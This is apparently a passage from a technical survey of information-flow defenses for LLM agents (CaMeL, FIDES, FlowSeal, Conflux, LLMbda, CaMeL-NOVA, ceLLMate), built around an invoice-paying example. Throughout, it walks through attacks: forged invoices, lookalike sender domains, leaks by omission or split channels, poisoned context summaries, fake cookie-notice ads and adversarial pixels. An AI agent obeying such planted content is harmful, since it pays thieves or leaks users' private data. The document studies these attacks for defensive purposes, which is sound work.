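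In the invoice job, Acme might send a bill and then a reminder a week later. If the planner writes a loop that pays every Acme invoice under £500, the agent pays the same bill twice. Both payments go to Acme's saved account, so `pay` allows them.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time, as it happens, so it can't naturally express a rule about the whole run. In one of their examples, a security team requires the agent to resolve or escalate an incident ticket before it finishes. Checking calls one by one can't enforce this, because the violation is a call that never happens. CaMeLoT can check the program for this violation before the run.

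The duplicate payment is harder for CaMeLoT to prevent. Its model checker has no access to the invoice numbers and treats a loop as able to repeat any number of times. A formula that forbade a second payment would therefore also reject a program that pays two genuine bills. The software would instead have to keep a list of paid invoice numbers and check it during the run.

### Leaks that look like routine work

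A planted instruction isn't necessary to exploit an incomplete policy. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, study personal agents that deal with other people on their owner's behalf. In their main example, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. She uses only ordinary requests:

- In the shared-page lure, Emily asks the agent to fill in its section of a shared page of professional notes, and the agent writes the diagnosis there.
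- In disclosure by omission, she lists true and invented facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The remaining entries reveal the truth, although the agent wrote nothing.
- In the split-channel attack, she asks by email for a reply of just "completed", while a shared page tells the agent to enter the details there.

The researchers first tried the attacks against an agent whose prompt told it to verify who was asking and get the data owner's consent. The agent often did not recognize these tasks as requests for information, so it skipped those checks. They then tested their own defense, FlowSeal. Each figure in the table is the percentage of sensitive items that leaked across 105 scenarios, each run three times.

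| Attack | Consent procedure in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier attacks | 1.9–3.0 | 0.0–0.3 |
| Shared-page lure | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure by omission | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Split channels | 43.8 | 2.2 |

FlowSeal labels each sensitive record with its owner and tracks which records the agent has read. Software outside the model intercepts every tool call. It allows writes to people the owner trusts, blocks writes to known bad accounts, and has a separate model check writes to anyone else. That model receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and returns "safe" or "blocked". The agent can request the owner's consent to share a record.

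Shim and colleagues didn't test CaMeL or FIDES. They argue that FIDES would be vulnerable because its language model enforces the policy, but according to Costa and colleagues, FIDES uses software to check the labels before each tool call. With a correct label on the diagnosis and a rule for edits to shared pages, CaMeL or FIDES should block the shared-page and split-channel attacks without relying on a model's judgment.

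Disclosure by omission is harder to stop with labels. Suppose the user adds "and complete Acme's supplier form" to the invoice job. The form lists five possible approval limits and asks her agent to delete the wrong ones, so the £500 that remains tells Acme where to keep its bills. If the limit is labeled private, a CaMeL program might be:

```
for entry in form.entries:
    if entry.amount != limit:
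        delete_entry(entry.id)
```

The entry's number came from Acme's own form, so a rule that checks only the arguments allows the deletion. Strict mode would give the deletion the label of the condition it depends on, but this helps only if someone has written a confidentiality rule for `delete_entry`, a tool that doesn't appear to send anything.

FlowSeal's software has lists of reading, writing and sharing tools, and runs any tool not on them without a check. The researchers note that an attacker could split one fact across several harmless-looking writes, but they didn't test this. They also excluded prompt injection from their threat model, so the low leak rates don't show how the separate model would handle planted instructions.

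The design depends on that model. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed answer of "safe", the shared-page lure leaked 24.9% of items. With a fixed answer of "blocked", leaks fell to 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the honest tasks. With the model in place, the agent completed 72.4% of them, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five prompt-based defenses. None of those tasks required private data. In a separate test where the owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal shared the requested records 32.7% of the time, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four of the other defenses, because FlowSeal asked for consent less often.

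### Whose authority the agent uses

The rules so far concern data and tools, not whether the people behind an action had the right to take it. Suppose the user works in a company's accounts department and asks the agent to pay the invoices on a list kept by Ben, a colleague who isn't allowed to make payments. Ben adds a bill from a supplier who is already a saved payee. The account number is trusted, so `pay` allows the payment, and Ben has spent company money without the authority to do so.

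Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, call this privilege escalation. They define it as an action that goes ahead although someone who influenced it isn't allowed to perform it. The influence may come from a planted instruction or, as with Ben's list, from data that the user asked the agent to use. Their defense, Conflux, takes permissions from the organization's existing access-control system and applies this rule:

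```
allow action a only if D is known and not empty,
                   and P(u, a) holds for every person u in D
```

*D* contains everyone whose information reached the agent's decision or the important arguments of the call, and *P*(*u*, *a*) means that the organization lets *u* perform *a*. Adding a person to *D* can only remove permissions. Conflux would refuse a payment based on Ben's list, but it would let the agent update a customer record based on Ben's report if both he and the user may update that record. A single trusted or untrusted label would treat Ben the same way for every action.

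PFI also aims to prevent privilege escalation, but according to Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, none of PFI, CaMeL and FIDES guarantees that everyone who influenced an action had permission for it. They prove such a guarantee for Conflux if the software checks every action and the records of who influenced it are complete.

The paper compares three versions of the rule on 351 symbolic cases, without a language model. In 208 cases the task could be completed safely, and 48 cases offered an opportunity for escalation. Checking only the person who made the request let all 48 escalations through. Checking everyone who might have written the data stopped them, but it also refused 35 of the 208 safe tasks. Checking only the people who had actually contributed stopped all 48 and refused no safe task. The paper also proves that no safe rule using the same records and permissions can allow more, so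 better records are the only way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

Conflux would refuse the payment in the invoice job, because Acme wrote the email that supplies the amount and Acme isn't allowed to make payments from the user's account. The user's approval wouldn't change this, because under Conflux consent can't replace a missing permission. The agent could still carry out actions that don't depend on the email, but only before reading it.

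The guarantee also leaves out much of what the invoice job needs. It covers the kind of action but not its recipient or amount, and it excludes messages such as the accountant's summary. Conflux also checks arguments, but only those the tool's developer has marked as carrying authority, so an unmarked payment reference would go unchecked. The only AgentDojo runs so far read data without changing anything, so Conflux's effect on real attacks and on useful work is unknown.

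### Why policies stay loose

Stricter rules would close many of these gaps, but they also block useful work. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks off and on. The table also includes results for their own agent, Randori, which always enforces its labels. Before any outside data arrives, Randori's planner can mark an untrusted value as accepted, which they call endorsement.

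| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without an attack, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| Randori, no endorsement | not run | 26 of 48 |

Garby and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss as a halving, although the exact drops are 44% and 47%. The margins of error exceed 20 percentage points because there were only 16 different tasks. But the drop was about the same on both models, and the researchers cite a similar result from TypeGuard, another label-based agent. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with its policies. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of these tasks involve flows that no secure policy would allow.

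Paying a bill from an email is one such flow, so a developer who wants the invoice job to run without questions needs a looser rule. Endorsement gives up some protection to recover some of these tasks. Randori's plan contained the calls that the attacker needed in 423 attacked runs. The attack succeeded in two of them, both on a task that told the agent to follow a file's payment instructions.

Some policies reduce task completion less. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that generates rules for each task, and reports that agents using it completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. These losses often occurred because the generated policy relied on a wrong guess about the data or the workflow. Rules written for one task can permit the flows it needs, which probably explains much of the difference from CaMeL's fixed rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*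 (2026) tested FIDES's label policy and a policy based on the data's source, each combined with AgentDojo's built-in defense. Both kept attack success below 1%, but agents with the source-based policy completed fewer tasks than agents with the built-in defense alone. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that arranging the agents better in a multi-agent system can recover only some of the lost utility.

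### Results with the checks switched off

Because strict checks prevent agents from completing so many tasks, it matters whether a published result was obtained with them on. In the banking results, across the two models, 5 of the 622 completed attack runs succeeded with CaMeL's checks off, and none of 588 did with them on. Judged by these figures alone, the checks look unnecessary, since they stop very few attacks and reduce the number of completed tasks by almost half.

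But the benchmark hardly tests what the policies protect. Garby and colleagues sorted its 144 task-attack pairs by what the attacker needed. In 97, the attack requires a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so planning before reading is generally enough to stop it. Policies can matter in the other 47, but only if the quarantined model follows the planted text, and GPT-5.2 rarely does. Choi and colleagues' forged records, which work without planted instructions, succeeded far more often against CaMeL running without policies.

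An attack rate measured with the policy checks off is weak evidence of whether an attacker can change an account number or a payment reference. The number of completed tasks is also probably higher than it would be with a policy enforced. Both cautions apply to the Multi-CaMeL results, which Peters-Gill and colleagues obtained without policies. Combining security results from a run with the checks on and utility results from a run with them off would give figures for a system that nobody tested.

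### What an incomplete policy can guarantee

CaMeL prevents unplanned actions, such as forwarding the mailbox during the invoice job, even when the checks are off or rules are missing, so no one needs to have foreseen the attack.

The value of the guarantee depends on the plan. One banking task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs, the planner wrote a loop that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents. With the checks off, the attacker chose the tool through the file without the agent taking any unplanned action.

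Unless a rule covers a planned action's arguments, an attacker may be able to misuse the action, even if the confidentiality rules are complete. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), which proves a guarantee against disclosure by tools, notes that a harmful delete command carries no data and so needs a separate control. For example, an agent could delete the user's only copy of a contract without disclosing any of it.

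Blocking tools that have no rule makes some gaps visible. If `save_payee` has no rule, the program stops, and the user or developer learns that one is missing. The unchecked payment reference triggers no warning, because the agent pays the right company the invoiced amount and reports that the job is done.

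## The components that must be trusted: label sources, tools and runtime

Even a policy that covers every tool and argument fails if the labels it checks are wrong or if the software that enforces it has a bug. A system's trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. Narisetty and colleagues judge enforcement software by three requirements from a 1972 study by J. P. Anderson: it must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, the check before a tool call is small, but it relies on much other code.

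For the invoice job, that code includes at least the following.

| Component | What it must do | What one fault could permit |
|---|---|---|
| Code that assigns the first label | mark each email as untrusted and list its readers | the agent pays a thief's account without asking |
| Tool wrappers | report where each field really came from | a stranger's display name appears as the sender, so his invoice passes as Acme's |
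| Tool annotations | declare which labels each tool accepts | `pay` accepts an account number from any email |
| Interpreter | carry labels through every operation | the account number loses its untrusted label on the way to `pay` |
| Isolation between the models | keep email text away from the planner, and tools away from the quarantined model | a planted instruction adds a step that forwards the user's mail |
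| Policy engine | run before every call and compare labels correctly | a payment that takes another route to the bank goes through unchecked |
| Host computer | protect the running software and the stored passwords | malware changes a label or calls the bank directly |

### One wrong label

Suppose a developer wants to spare the user some approvals, so the mailbox tool labels mail from Acme as trusted:

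```
integrity = "trusted" if sender.endswith("acme.example") else "untrusted"
```

A thief registers the domain `notacme.example`, which passes this test, and sends an invoice with his own account number. The interpreter correctly copies the email's trusted label to the account number, and the policy correctly accepts it. The payment goes through without an approval request. Strict mode doesn't help, because the amount the program tests is also labeled trusted. CaMeLoT's check before the run would also approve the program, since it takes the list of trusted sources as given.

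This mistake can do more damage in FIDES than in CaMeL, because FIDES also uses its labels to decide what the planner reads. Unless its confidentiality label hides it, the email stays in the planner's conversation, where a planted instruction can redirect the planner. CaMeL's planner has already finished writing its program by then.

Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail when the software has to decide which email header, passage of text or other agent to trust. A trusted source can also contain text written by outsiders. For example, a company might label its supplier database as trusted even though suppliers enter their bank details through a web form.

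### Forgotten labels in Microsoft's release

A developer can also forget the label. Narisetty and colleagues say that the deployed form of FIDES treats a missing label as trusted. They cite the original research paper, but Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the post that announced the release, confirms this directly. It lists as a known limitation that the software treats an unlabeled tool as both trusted and public, so one omission removes the protections against both theft and leaks.

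The release came out in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. It follows the design by Costa and colleagues, and by default it hides untrusted results from the main model in variables. The developer writes a label into each tool that fetches data, marking the data as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or "user identity", the most sensitive level. For a tool that acts, the developer can refuse untrusted content or set the highest confidentiality level the tool accepts. The software can ask the user to approve a violation instead of blocking it.

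If the developer of the invoice agent forgets to label `search_email`, nothing marks its results as untrusted or private, because the search terms came from the user. The software hides only untrusted results from the main model, so the model reads the planted instruction. `pay` refuses untrusted content, but no content has that label. `send_email` accepts public content, and the whole mailbox now counts as public. The agent can forward the user's mail as if it had no defense, and the audit log would show that every check passed.

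Microsoft is asking developers whether tools without a label should count as untrusted instead. The same missing label would then stop `pay`, and someone would notice. This follows the old security principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses anything not explicitly allowed. Developers would have to label every harmless internal tool before a sensitive tool would accept its results, which may be why the release doesn't do this already. The proposal also covers only integrity, so an unlabeled mailbox could still count as public.

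Annotations on tools that take actions need the same care. Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. According to the post's introduction, FIDES refuses to post a comment while untrusted content is in scope, but the printed code gives the commenting tool only a confidentiality limit. That limit stops the attack in the walkthrough because the agent has already read a private file. If no other limit applies, a hostile bug report could still make an agent that has not read private data post text of the attacker's choosing.

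The three confidentiality levels are also coarser than the labels described in Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, which can name the people allowed to read a value. In the release, a tool's limit is the same for every recipient. If the developer lets `send_email` accept private content so that it can send the accountant the summary, the limit no longer stops private content from going to anyone else. A separate tool that emails only the accountant would avoid this.

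### The software between the label and the payment

A correct label still has to survive every operation between the email and the payment. The CaMeL bug that Choi and colleagues found removed it from values that the quarantined model extracted. Garby and colleagues found another fault in the same interpreter, which treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a string. A planner might do this without any bad intent:

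```
pay(account=f"{invoice.account}", amount=invoice.amount)
```

Programmers often write code like this to make sure a value is text. Here the thief's account number would be labeled as trusted, and `pay` would accept it. Garby and colleagues mention the fault in a footnote and don't measure how often planners write such code. They also point out that CaMeL's tracking rules have no formal definition apart from the Python code itself, so a reviewer has nothing to check the code against. The two leaks they report, through untaken branches and retries, went unnoticed for similar reasons.

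The isolation between the models can fail even if the interpreter is correct. For instance, a developer might paste a debugging log that quotes the email into the planner's prompt. Giving the quarantined model a tool is also dangerous, even one that only fetches web pages, because the model can leak data in the web addresses it requests.

The policy engine protects only the routes that pass through it. If the agent has a tool that runs shell commands, one permitted command could contact the bank's server, and the rule for `pay` would never run. All of this software also runs on a computer that holds the user's passwords. Narisetty and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't control the enforcement layer, but an attacker who can run programs on that computer may break this assumption.

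### When software summarizes a long conversation

During a long session, an agent can lose track of who wrote a piece of text. As the conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, the software asks a model to summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a user message, and the code of eight other agent programs does the same.

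One study examined how context compaction affects Progent, in which a model writes a policy from the latest user message. In one example, the user asks how much she spent in March, and a bank transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because her question doesn't call for one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent's model reads the summary as the user's request and writes a policy that permits one transfer, to the attacker's account.

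The attack can work without an injected instruction. In another test, the user stated which account to pay. An attacker's notice gave a different one as plain data, and the user then asked the agent to pay the rent. When a frontier model wrote the summary, the new policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies written from the user's own words never allowed it. Frontier models often flagged injected instructions in their summaries but rarely flagged false data.

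Progent normally writes one policy per session, which would avoid this failure. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed only 12% of later tasks with a fixed policy, compared with 68% when the policy was rewritten each time.

They also prove that better summaries can't solve the problem. Let *p*_L be the probability that a policy admits the account in a record when a genuine supplier wrote the record, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. If the software sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part, then

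*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. If the distance is 0.1 and the software admits 95% of genuine records, it must admit at least 85% of forged ones. A perfect imitation makes the distance zero, and the software then admits both equally often.

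Labels supply the missing information about who wrote the text, but only if compaction preserves them. Fei and colleagues didn't test CaMeL or FIDES. A labeled agent would have the same problem if its software gave the summary the trusted label of a user message. An earlier email from the thief could leave a line in the summary that lists the thief's account number as Acme's. The planner could copy that number into its next program, and `pay` would accept it, as it did with the pasted payment note.

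The safe rule is to give a summary the labels of everything it covers, although one untrusted email then makes the whole summary untrusted. Microsoft's release similarly keeps a run untrusted after untrusted text enters the main model's context, unless the developer drops that text. Microsoft is considering labels that relax when the software compacts the context. This would be safe only if the summary kept nothing from the untrusted text, but summaries are meant to keep the important parts of what they cover. An agent that left emails in variables and summarized only trusted messages would avoid this problem.

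For Progent, Fei and colleagues built a gate that keeps the user's words separate from the summary. The software attaches a cryptographic code to each user message on arrival and copies the messages unchanged through compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy-writing model receives only the user's messages. The gate also checks their order and completeness, since an attacker who could edit the saved session might otherwise repeat an old payment request or delete a later cancellation. If a check fails, the agent gets no permissions. No attacker action completed in 40 attacked AgentDojo runs, and eight attacks designed against the gate also failed. The gate still treats text that the user pastes into a message as the user's own.

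### LLMbda: proving the interpreter correct

Most of the faults so far are ordinary programming errors, and a formal proof can rule out some of them. Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda to do this. It attaches a label to every value and to the conversation with the model. Sending a message adds the message's label to the conversation, and any reply carries the conversation's label. If the reply is code, the interpreter runs it under that label. The code therefore can't produce anything more trusted than the text that led to it, unless an earlier step explicitly marked that text as trusted.

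This makes the isolation between the models less critical. A developer creates a quarantined model with `fork`, which makes a temporary copy of the conversation, and `clear`, which empties the copy. If she forgot both commands and the planner read the thief's email, the planner's next program would run as untrusted. A `pay` tool that requires a trusted account would refuse the account number in that program, so the task would stop but no money would be lost.

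The main theorem is a form of noninterference that allows for random model replies and programs that never finish. Suppose two starting states differ only in data an observer is not allowed to see, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the probabilities of the results the observer can see from each state. Either may total less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem is that *D*₁ and *D*₂ are compatible, meaning that some single distribution with a total of at most 1 gives every result at least as much probability as each of them does.

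If every run finishes, compatible distributions are identical. Otherwise they can differ by a limited amount:

½ Σ |*D*₁(*q*) − *D*₂(*q*)| ≤ (*u*₁ + *u*₂) / 2,

where the sum is over the results *q*, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the probabilities of not finishing. Suppose the model picks one of two wordings for the accountant's email at random, and the program loops forever if the balance is low and the model picked the first. With a healthy balance, each wording arrives half the time. With a low one, the second wording arrives half the time and otherwise nothing does. The difference is 0.25, exactly the limit, so the theorem permits this leak. An accountant who receives the first wording learns that the balance is healthy.

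The proof uses a second version of the language's rules, which skips any step whose label the observer may not see and returns an empty value instead. This version finishes at least as often as the real one, so it gives every visible result at least as much probability. It also ignores the hidden data, so it gives the same distribution for both starting states, which is the one the definition requires.

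The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs the model writes during a run, whereas FIDES's theorem covers one fixed agent loop. Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that its results follow the same probabilities as the formal rules. The theorems therefore describe the program that calls the model, with no separate implementation that could differ from it.

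On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, succeeded in two of 1,296 runs with GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. Both were GPT-5.2 runs of the task that told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request.

Planning first stops all but 47 of the task-attack pairs, so only those 47 test the labels. The researchers calculate that even a perfect score on them shows only that a model resists at least 92% of such attacks.

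### What LLMbda still takes on trust

The theorems show that LLMbda tracks labels correctly, but not that the labels are right. An unlabeled value counts as trusted and public, as in Microsoft's release. The researchers' list of Randori's tools labels only file contents as untrusted. If the list is complete, Randori trusts the text that accompanies an incoming payment, even though that text comes from the sender.

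The interpreter will also enforce a rule that is too weak. Randori's `send_money` tool requires a trusted recipient, but its `schedule_transaction` tool requires only a trusted amount. Suppose the user asks the agent to schedule £400 to the account in Acme's latest invoice, which is a file on her computer. The amount comes from her request, so the rule would allow the payment even if the invoice were forged and listed a thief's account. The researchers describe their rules as a deliberate simplification of CaMeL's. Looser rules block fewer legitimate tasks, which may be part of why Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL.

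Endorsement, the command that marks an untrusted value as trusted, leaves the largest gap. In both successful attacks, Randori's planner had endorsed the file's contents before the agent read them. Garby and colleagues say that the attack fails without endorsement, but they tested this only on the two models that had resisted the attack even with endorsement, so the claim rests on the system's design rather than on the test. In the invoice job, the planner could endorse the account number because the user asked the agent to pay the invoice, and the system would then accept the thief's number.

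LLMbda limits the damage endorsement can do in two ways. An endorsement in code that came from untrusted text has no effect, because the result can't be more trusted than the code. A second theorem shows that confidentiality holds whatever a program endorses and whatever the attacker writes in the untrusted inputs.

However, endorsing text and then generating code from it would give any endorsements in that code full effect. The researchers sketch a version that refuses to endorse the same value twice, which would have blocked none of Randori's endorsements. They also sketch a version that accepts only values from a short fixed list. That list can't include an account number the planner doesn't have in advance, so this version would block the payments for which Randori most needs endorsement.

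The proofs also cover only the program itself. Randori's bank is a simulation written in LLMbda, and ordinary Python code copies its final state back into the benchmark. A real bank connection would be unverified code, and a fault in it could pay the wrong account after every check had passed. The proofs don't cover the network call to the model either. Anyone relying on the proofs must also trust Lean's proof checker and compiler, three standard mathematical axioms, the operating system and the hardware.

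The proofs also rely on the company that runs the model, because they treat each reply as depending only on the current conversation. If the company's service remembered earlier conversations, the thief's email could still influence a conversation that LLMbda had cleared, and the reply would carry no untrusted label.

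## Agents that work through screens and images

Even a correct interpreter with correct labels needs a tool call that it can check. In the invoice job so far, it could check `pay` because the call takes the account and the amount as named arguments. But many banks offer their customers only a website. A computer-use agent can use that website by taking a screenshot, choosing a point on it, and clicking or typing there.

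On the bank's website, the payment step might look like this:

```
open_page("<the bank's payment page>")
click(find("the box for the account number"))
type(invoice.account)
click(find("the box for the amount"))
type(invoice.amount)
click(find("the Confirm payment button"))
```

`find` takes a screenshot and uses a quarantined vision model to get an element's coordinates. The rule for `pay` never runs because the program doesn't call `pay`. A rule for `type` would receive the account number and its untrusted label, but not the name of the field where the number is typed. A rule for `click` would receive only the coordinates.

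Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent click only at the point (246, 1023). The rule is meaningless because that point may hold a different button on another website or at another screen size. Blocking a destination doesn't work well either. When they stopped an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, it could still get there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

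An ordinary computer-use agent looks at the screen before every action, but CaMeL's planner must write its whole program before the first screenshot. A bank's page might show a cookie notice, a sign-in form or a maintenance message, and the program needs a branch for each.

### One label for a whole screenshot

A screenshot of the bank's page may contain the bank's own buttons, the user's balance, and payment references written by other people. FIDES gives a model's answer the combined labels of everything the model read, so any answer taken from this screenshot is both untrusted and private, including the coordinates of the "Confirm payment" button. If the rule for `click` requires trusted coordinates, it blocks every click. If it accepts untrusted coordinates, it also accepts those that an attacker chose.

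According to *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a single label for a whole website fails in the same way. If the software trusts everything on a shopping site, a planted review can trigger a purchase. If it trusts nothing there, the user has to approve every consequential action. A single list of permitted readers for the whole site also can't separate public reviews from private account details.

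When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL and FIDES to computer-use agents, they left out the label policies, so nothing checks where the values their agents use came from.

### A plan for a screen the planner can't see

Their main design is CaMeL-NOVA, in which NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action". It works as follows:

1. The planner reads the user's request, a list of tools and a long set of general instructions. It writes one program with branches for the situations it expects, and it never receives anything from the screen.
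2. To observe, the program has the quarantined model describe the screenshot, or has software list the text and elements on the page.
3. To verify, the program passes that description to `verify_hypothesis`, along with a prediction that the planner wrote. A model compares the two under a fixed prompt and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter then takes the matching branch.
4. To act, the program looks for the element it needs, in the screenshot and in the page's list of elements, and clicks or types at the coordinates it gets back.
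5. Software compares the screen before and after the action. If nothing changed, the program can try another description of the element or use a fallback branch.

On the bank's website, the program might begin like this:

```
seen = summarize_screenshot("what is on the screen?")
if verify_hypothesis(seen, "a cookie notice is visible") == "OK":
    click(find("the button that accepts cookies"))
```

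Nearly every browser task needs steps like these, so the researchers put them in the general instructions and left the planner to work out the steps specific to each task. Separating the planner from the quarantined model can also protect privacy, because a user could run the quarantined model on her own computer and the company that runs the planner would never receive a screenshot of her bank account.

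### Results on OSWorld

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, whose desktop tasks use programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Software can score 339 of the 369 tasks. For most of the tests, the researchers used only the tasks that the screen-reading model had solved as an ordinary agent in one attempt of at most 15 steps. The table shows the percentage of those tasks that the protected agents completed in at least one of several attempts.

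| Design | Model that reads the screen | Tasks | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with a generic prompt | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 6.7 | 18.3 | not run |
| CaMeL-NOVA | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 65.0 |
| CaMeL-NOVA | OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9 | 48.7 | 63.2 |
| CaMeL-NOVA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4 | 52.3 | 56.9 |
| FIDES version of NOVA | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 33.3 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
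| CaMeL-NOVA | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | all 339 | 15.0 | 22.7 | not run |

NOVA's instructions made CaMeL usable on these tasks. However, the researchers developed those instructions by studying plans that had succeeded on OSWorld, so the agents might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Foerster and colleagues also report that their design improves small open models by up to 19%. This figure compares three attempts by CaMeL-NOVA (29.0%) with one attempt by UI-TARS alone (24.4%), and both numbers include the 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. With one attempt each, CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 of the 339 scored tasks and UI-TARS alone solved 60.

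The results for several attempts apply only if something can pick out the successful one. That might be possible for a task such as changing a font, but an agent that tried the invoice job five times might pay Acme five times, so the one-attempt column is the relevant one for payments. That column may slightly understate how well the design performs, since an ordinary agent would probably also fail some of the tasks it had solved if it tried them again.

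CaMeL-NOVA's success depended more on the planner than on the model that read the screen. With up to five attempts at each of the same 60 tasks, it completed 65.0% with UI-TARS reading the screen, 66.7% with OpenCUA and 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, also with up to five attempts, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10, and the other seven solved four to six each. Weaker planners left out fallback branches or lacked good strategies for complicated programs.

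But GPT-5's lead came from its later attempts. On the first attempt it solved three of the 17 tasks, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved five. Gemini 3 Pro wrote much the same plan each time, so retrying seldom helped. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the planners, but it suggests that the best planner over five attempts may not be the best for a job that can run only once.

On those 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. FIDES sends its planner the full history at every step, while CaMeL calls its planner once for each plan. With up to five attempts per task, the paid models cost $5.40 for CaMeL-NOVA and $76.07 for the FIDES version.

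### A false cookie notice and an altered advertisement

CaMeL-NOVA's planner writes every action in advance, but the quarantined model's output determines where each click lands. The researchers built two branch steering attacks that exploit this.

In the first, the attacker buys advertising space on a page the agent will visit and fills it with a fake cookie notice. The program searches for a cookie notice, the quarantined model returns the location of the advertisement, and the click opens the attacker's site. Websites that sell advertising space usually check where an advertisement leads. The researchers got around this by linking the first fake notice to a harmless site that doesn't check, where a second fake notice led to the attacker's page. This works if the plan expects at least two cookie notices, because each `find` call searches whatever page is open at that moment.

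Suppose Acme posts its bills on a website that carries advertisements. A false notice there could send the invoice agent to a copy of the bank's sign-in page. If the next step in the plan opens the bank by its real address, the agent leaves the copy before typing anything. If the plan instead relies on a link on Acme's site to reach the bank, the agent could type the user's password into the copy.

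The second attack uses an advertisement with altered pixels, which look like random noise to a person. The user's task was to browse the natural products section of a medical website. The altered image made the quarantined model return the location of a link to a particular drug, with the explanation that the drug was a natural product. The researchers calculated the pixel changes for UI-TARS, a model that anyone can download. They demonstrated the attack on one page with one target and didn't measure how often it works.

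### Cross-checking the screen

Foerster and colleagues tried two defenses that check the quarantined model's answers. In the first, a separate model compares each answer with the page structure, the list of elements the browser reports. In the second, another model from a different company also compares the answer with the screenshot. The agent stops if either check finds a problem.

The researchers tuned both checks to detect false notices in advertisements and tested them on ten runs of the false-notice attack and the same 17 honest tasks. They tested the first check with a simple image advertisement. They tested the second with a more advanced advertisement that can contain its own page elements, because this type replaces the "Advertisement" tag that the first check relies on.

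| Check | Attacks flagged | Honest browser tasks flagged | Other honest tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 9 |
| Page structure and a second model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 9 |

These numbers are too small to give precise rates, but the checks performed poorly even on the one kind of attack they were tuned for. All the false alarms on browser tasks were about genuine cookie notices, and they accumulated over up to five attempts. On the first attempt, the page-structure check flagged none of the eight browser tasks, and the combined check flagged two.

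Neither check detected the altered image. The page structure was normal, and the model's answer fit the instruction and pointed to a real link rather than to the advertisement.

A broader check would cover more attacks but block more legitimate tasks. Like the prompt screeners described earlier, it would rely on a model to judge content that the attacker wrote.

A fixed restriction worked better in one case. When a plan restricted `find_element_by_text` to buttons, the simple image advertisement failed because the attacker can't put a real button in an image. The restriction doesn't stop advertisements that can contain their own elements.

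### Checking web requests instead of clicks

ceLLMate, the system that Meng and colleagues built, checks the requests that a browser sends to websites. On a shopping site, for example, a request to one address places an order, whichever button the agent clicked. COBRA later adapted this proxy to check requests against each branch's limits.

1. A website's developers publish a sitemap like the ones that COBRA uses, along with ready-made policies such as "allow a purchase up to a set amount".
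2. A model reads the user's request and the descriptions of those policies, but nothing from the web. It chooses the narrowest set of policies that the task needs and fills in any amounts, and the user confirms the result.
3. A browser extension then checks every request that the agent's session sends.

For the invoice job, the policy could allow one payment of up to £500. The extension can count requests, so a reminder from Acme would not cause a second payment. If the request doesn't contain the amount, the extension can read it from a part of the page that the sitemap identifies. The extension may read an out-of-date amount if the agent changes it and clicks immediately, so ceLLMate also slows the agent down.

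Meng and colleagues report that ceLLMate blocked the attacks in the WASP benchmark and added 7.25% to 15% to the agent's running time. Frontier models chose the right policies over 94% of the time. The researchers wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, and it covers 51 operations. They say that where a sitemap is incomplete, ceLLMate gives no more protection than the user has today.

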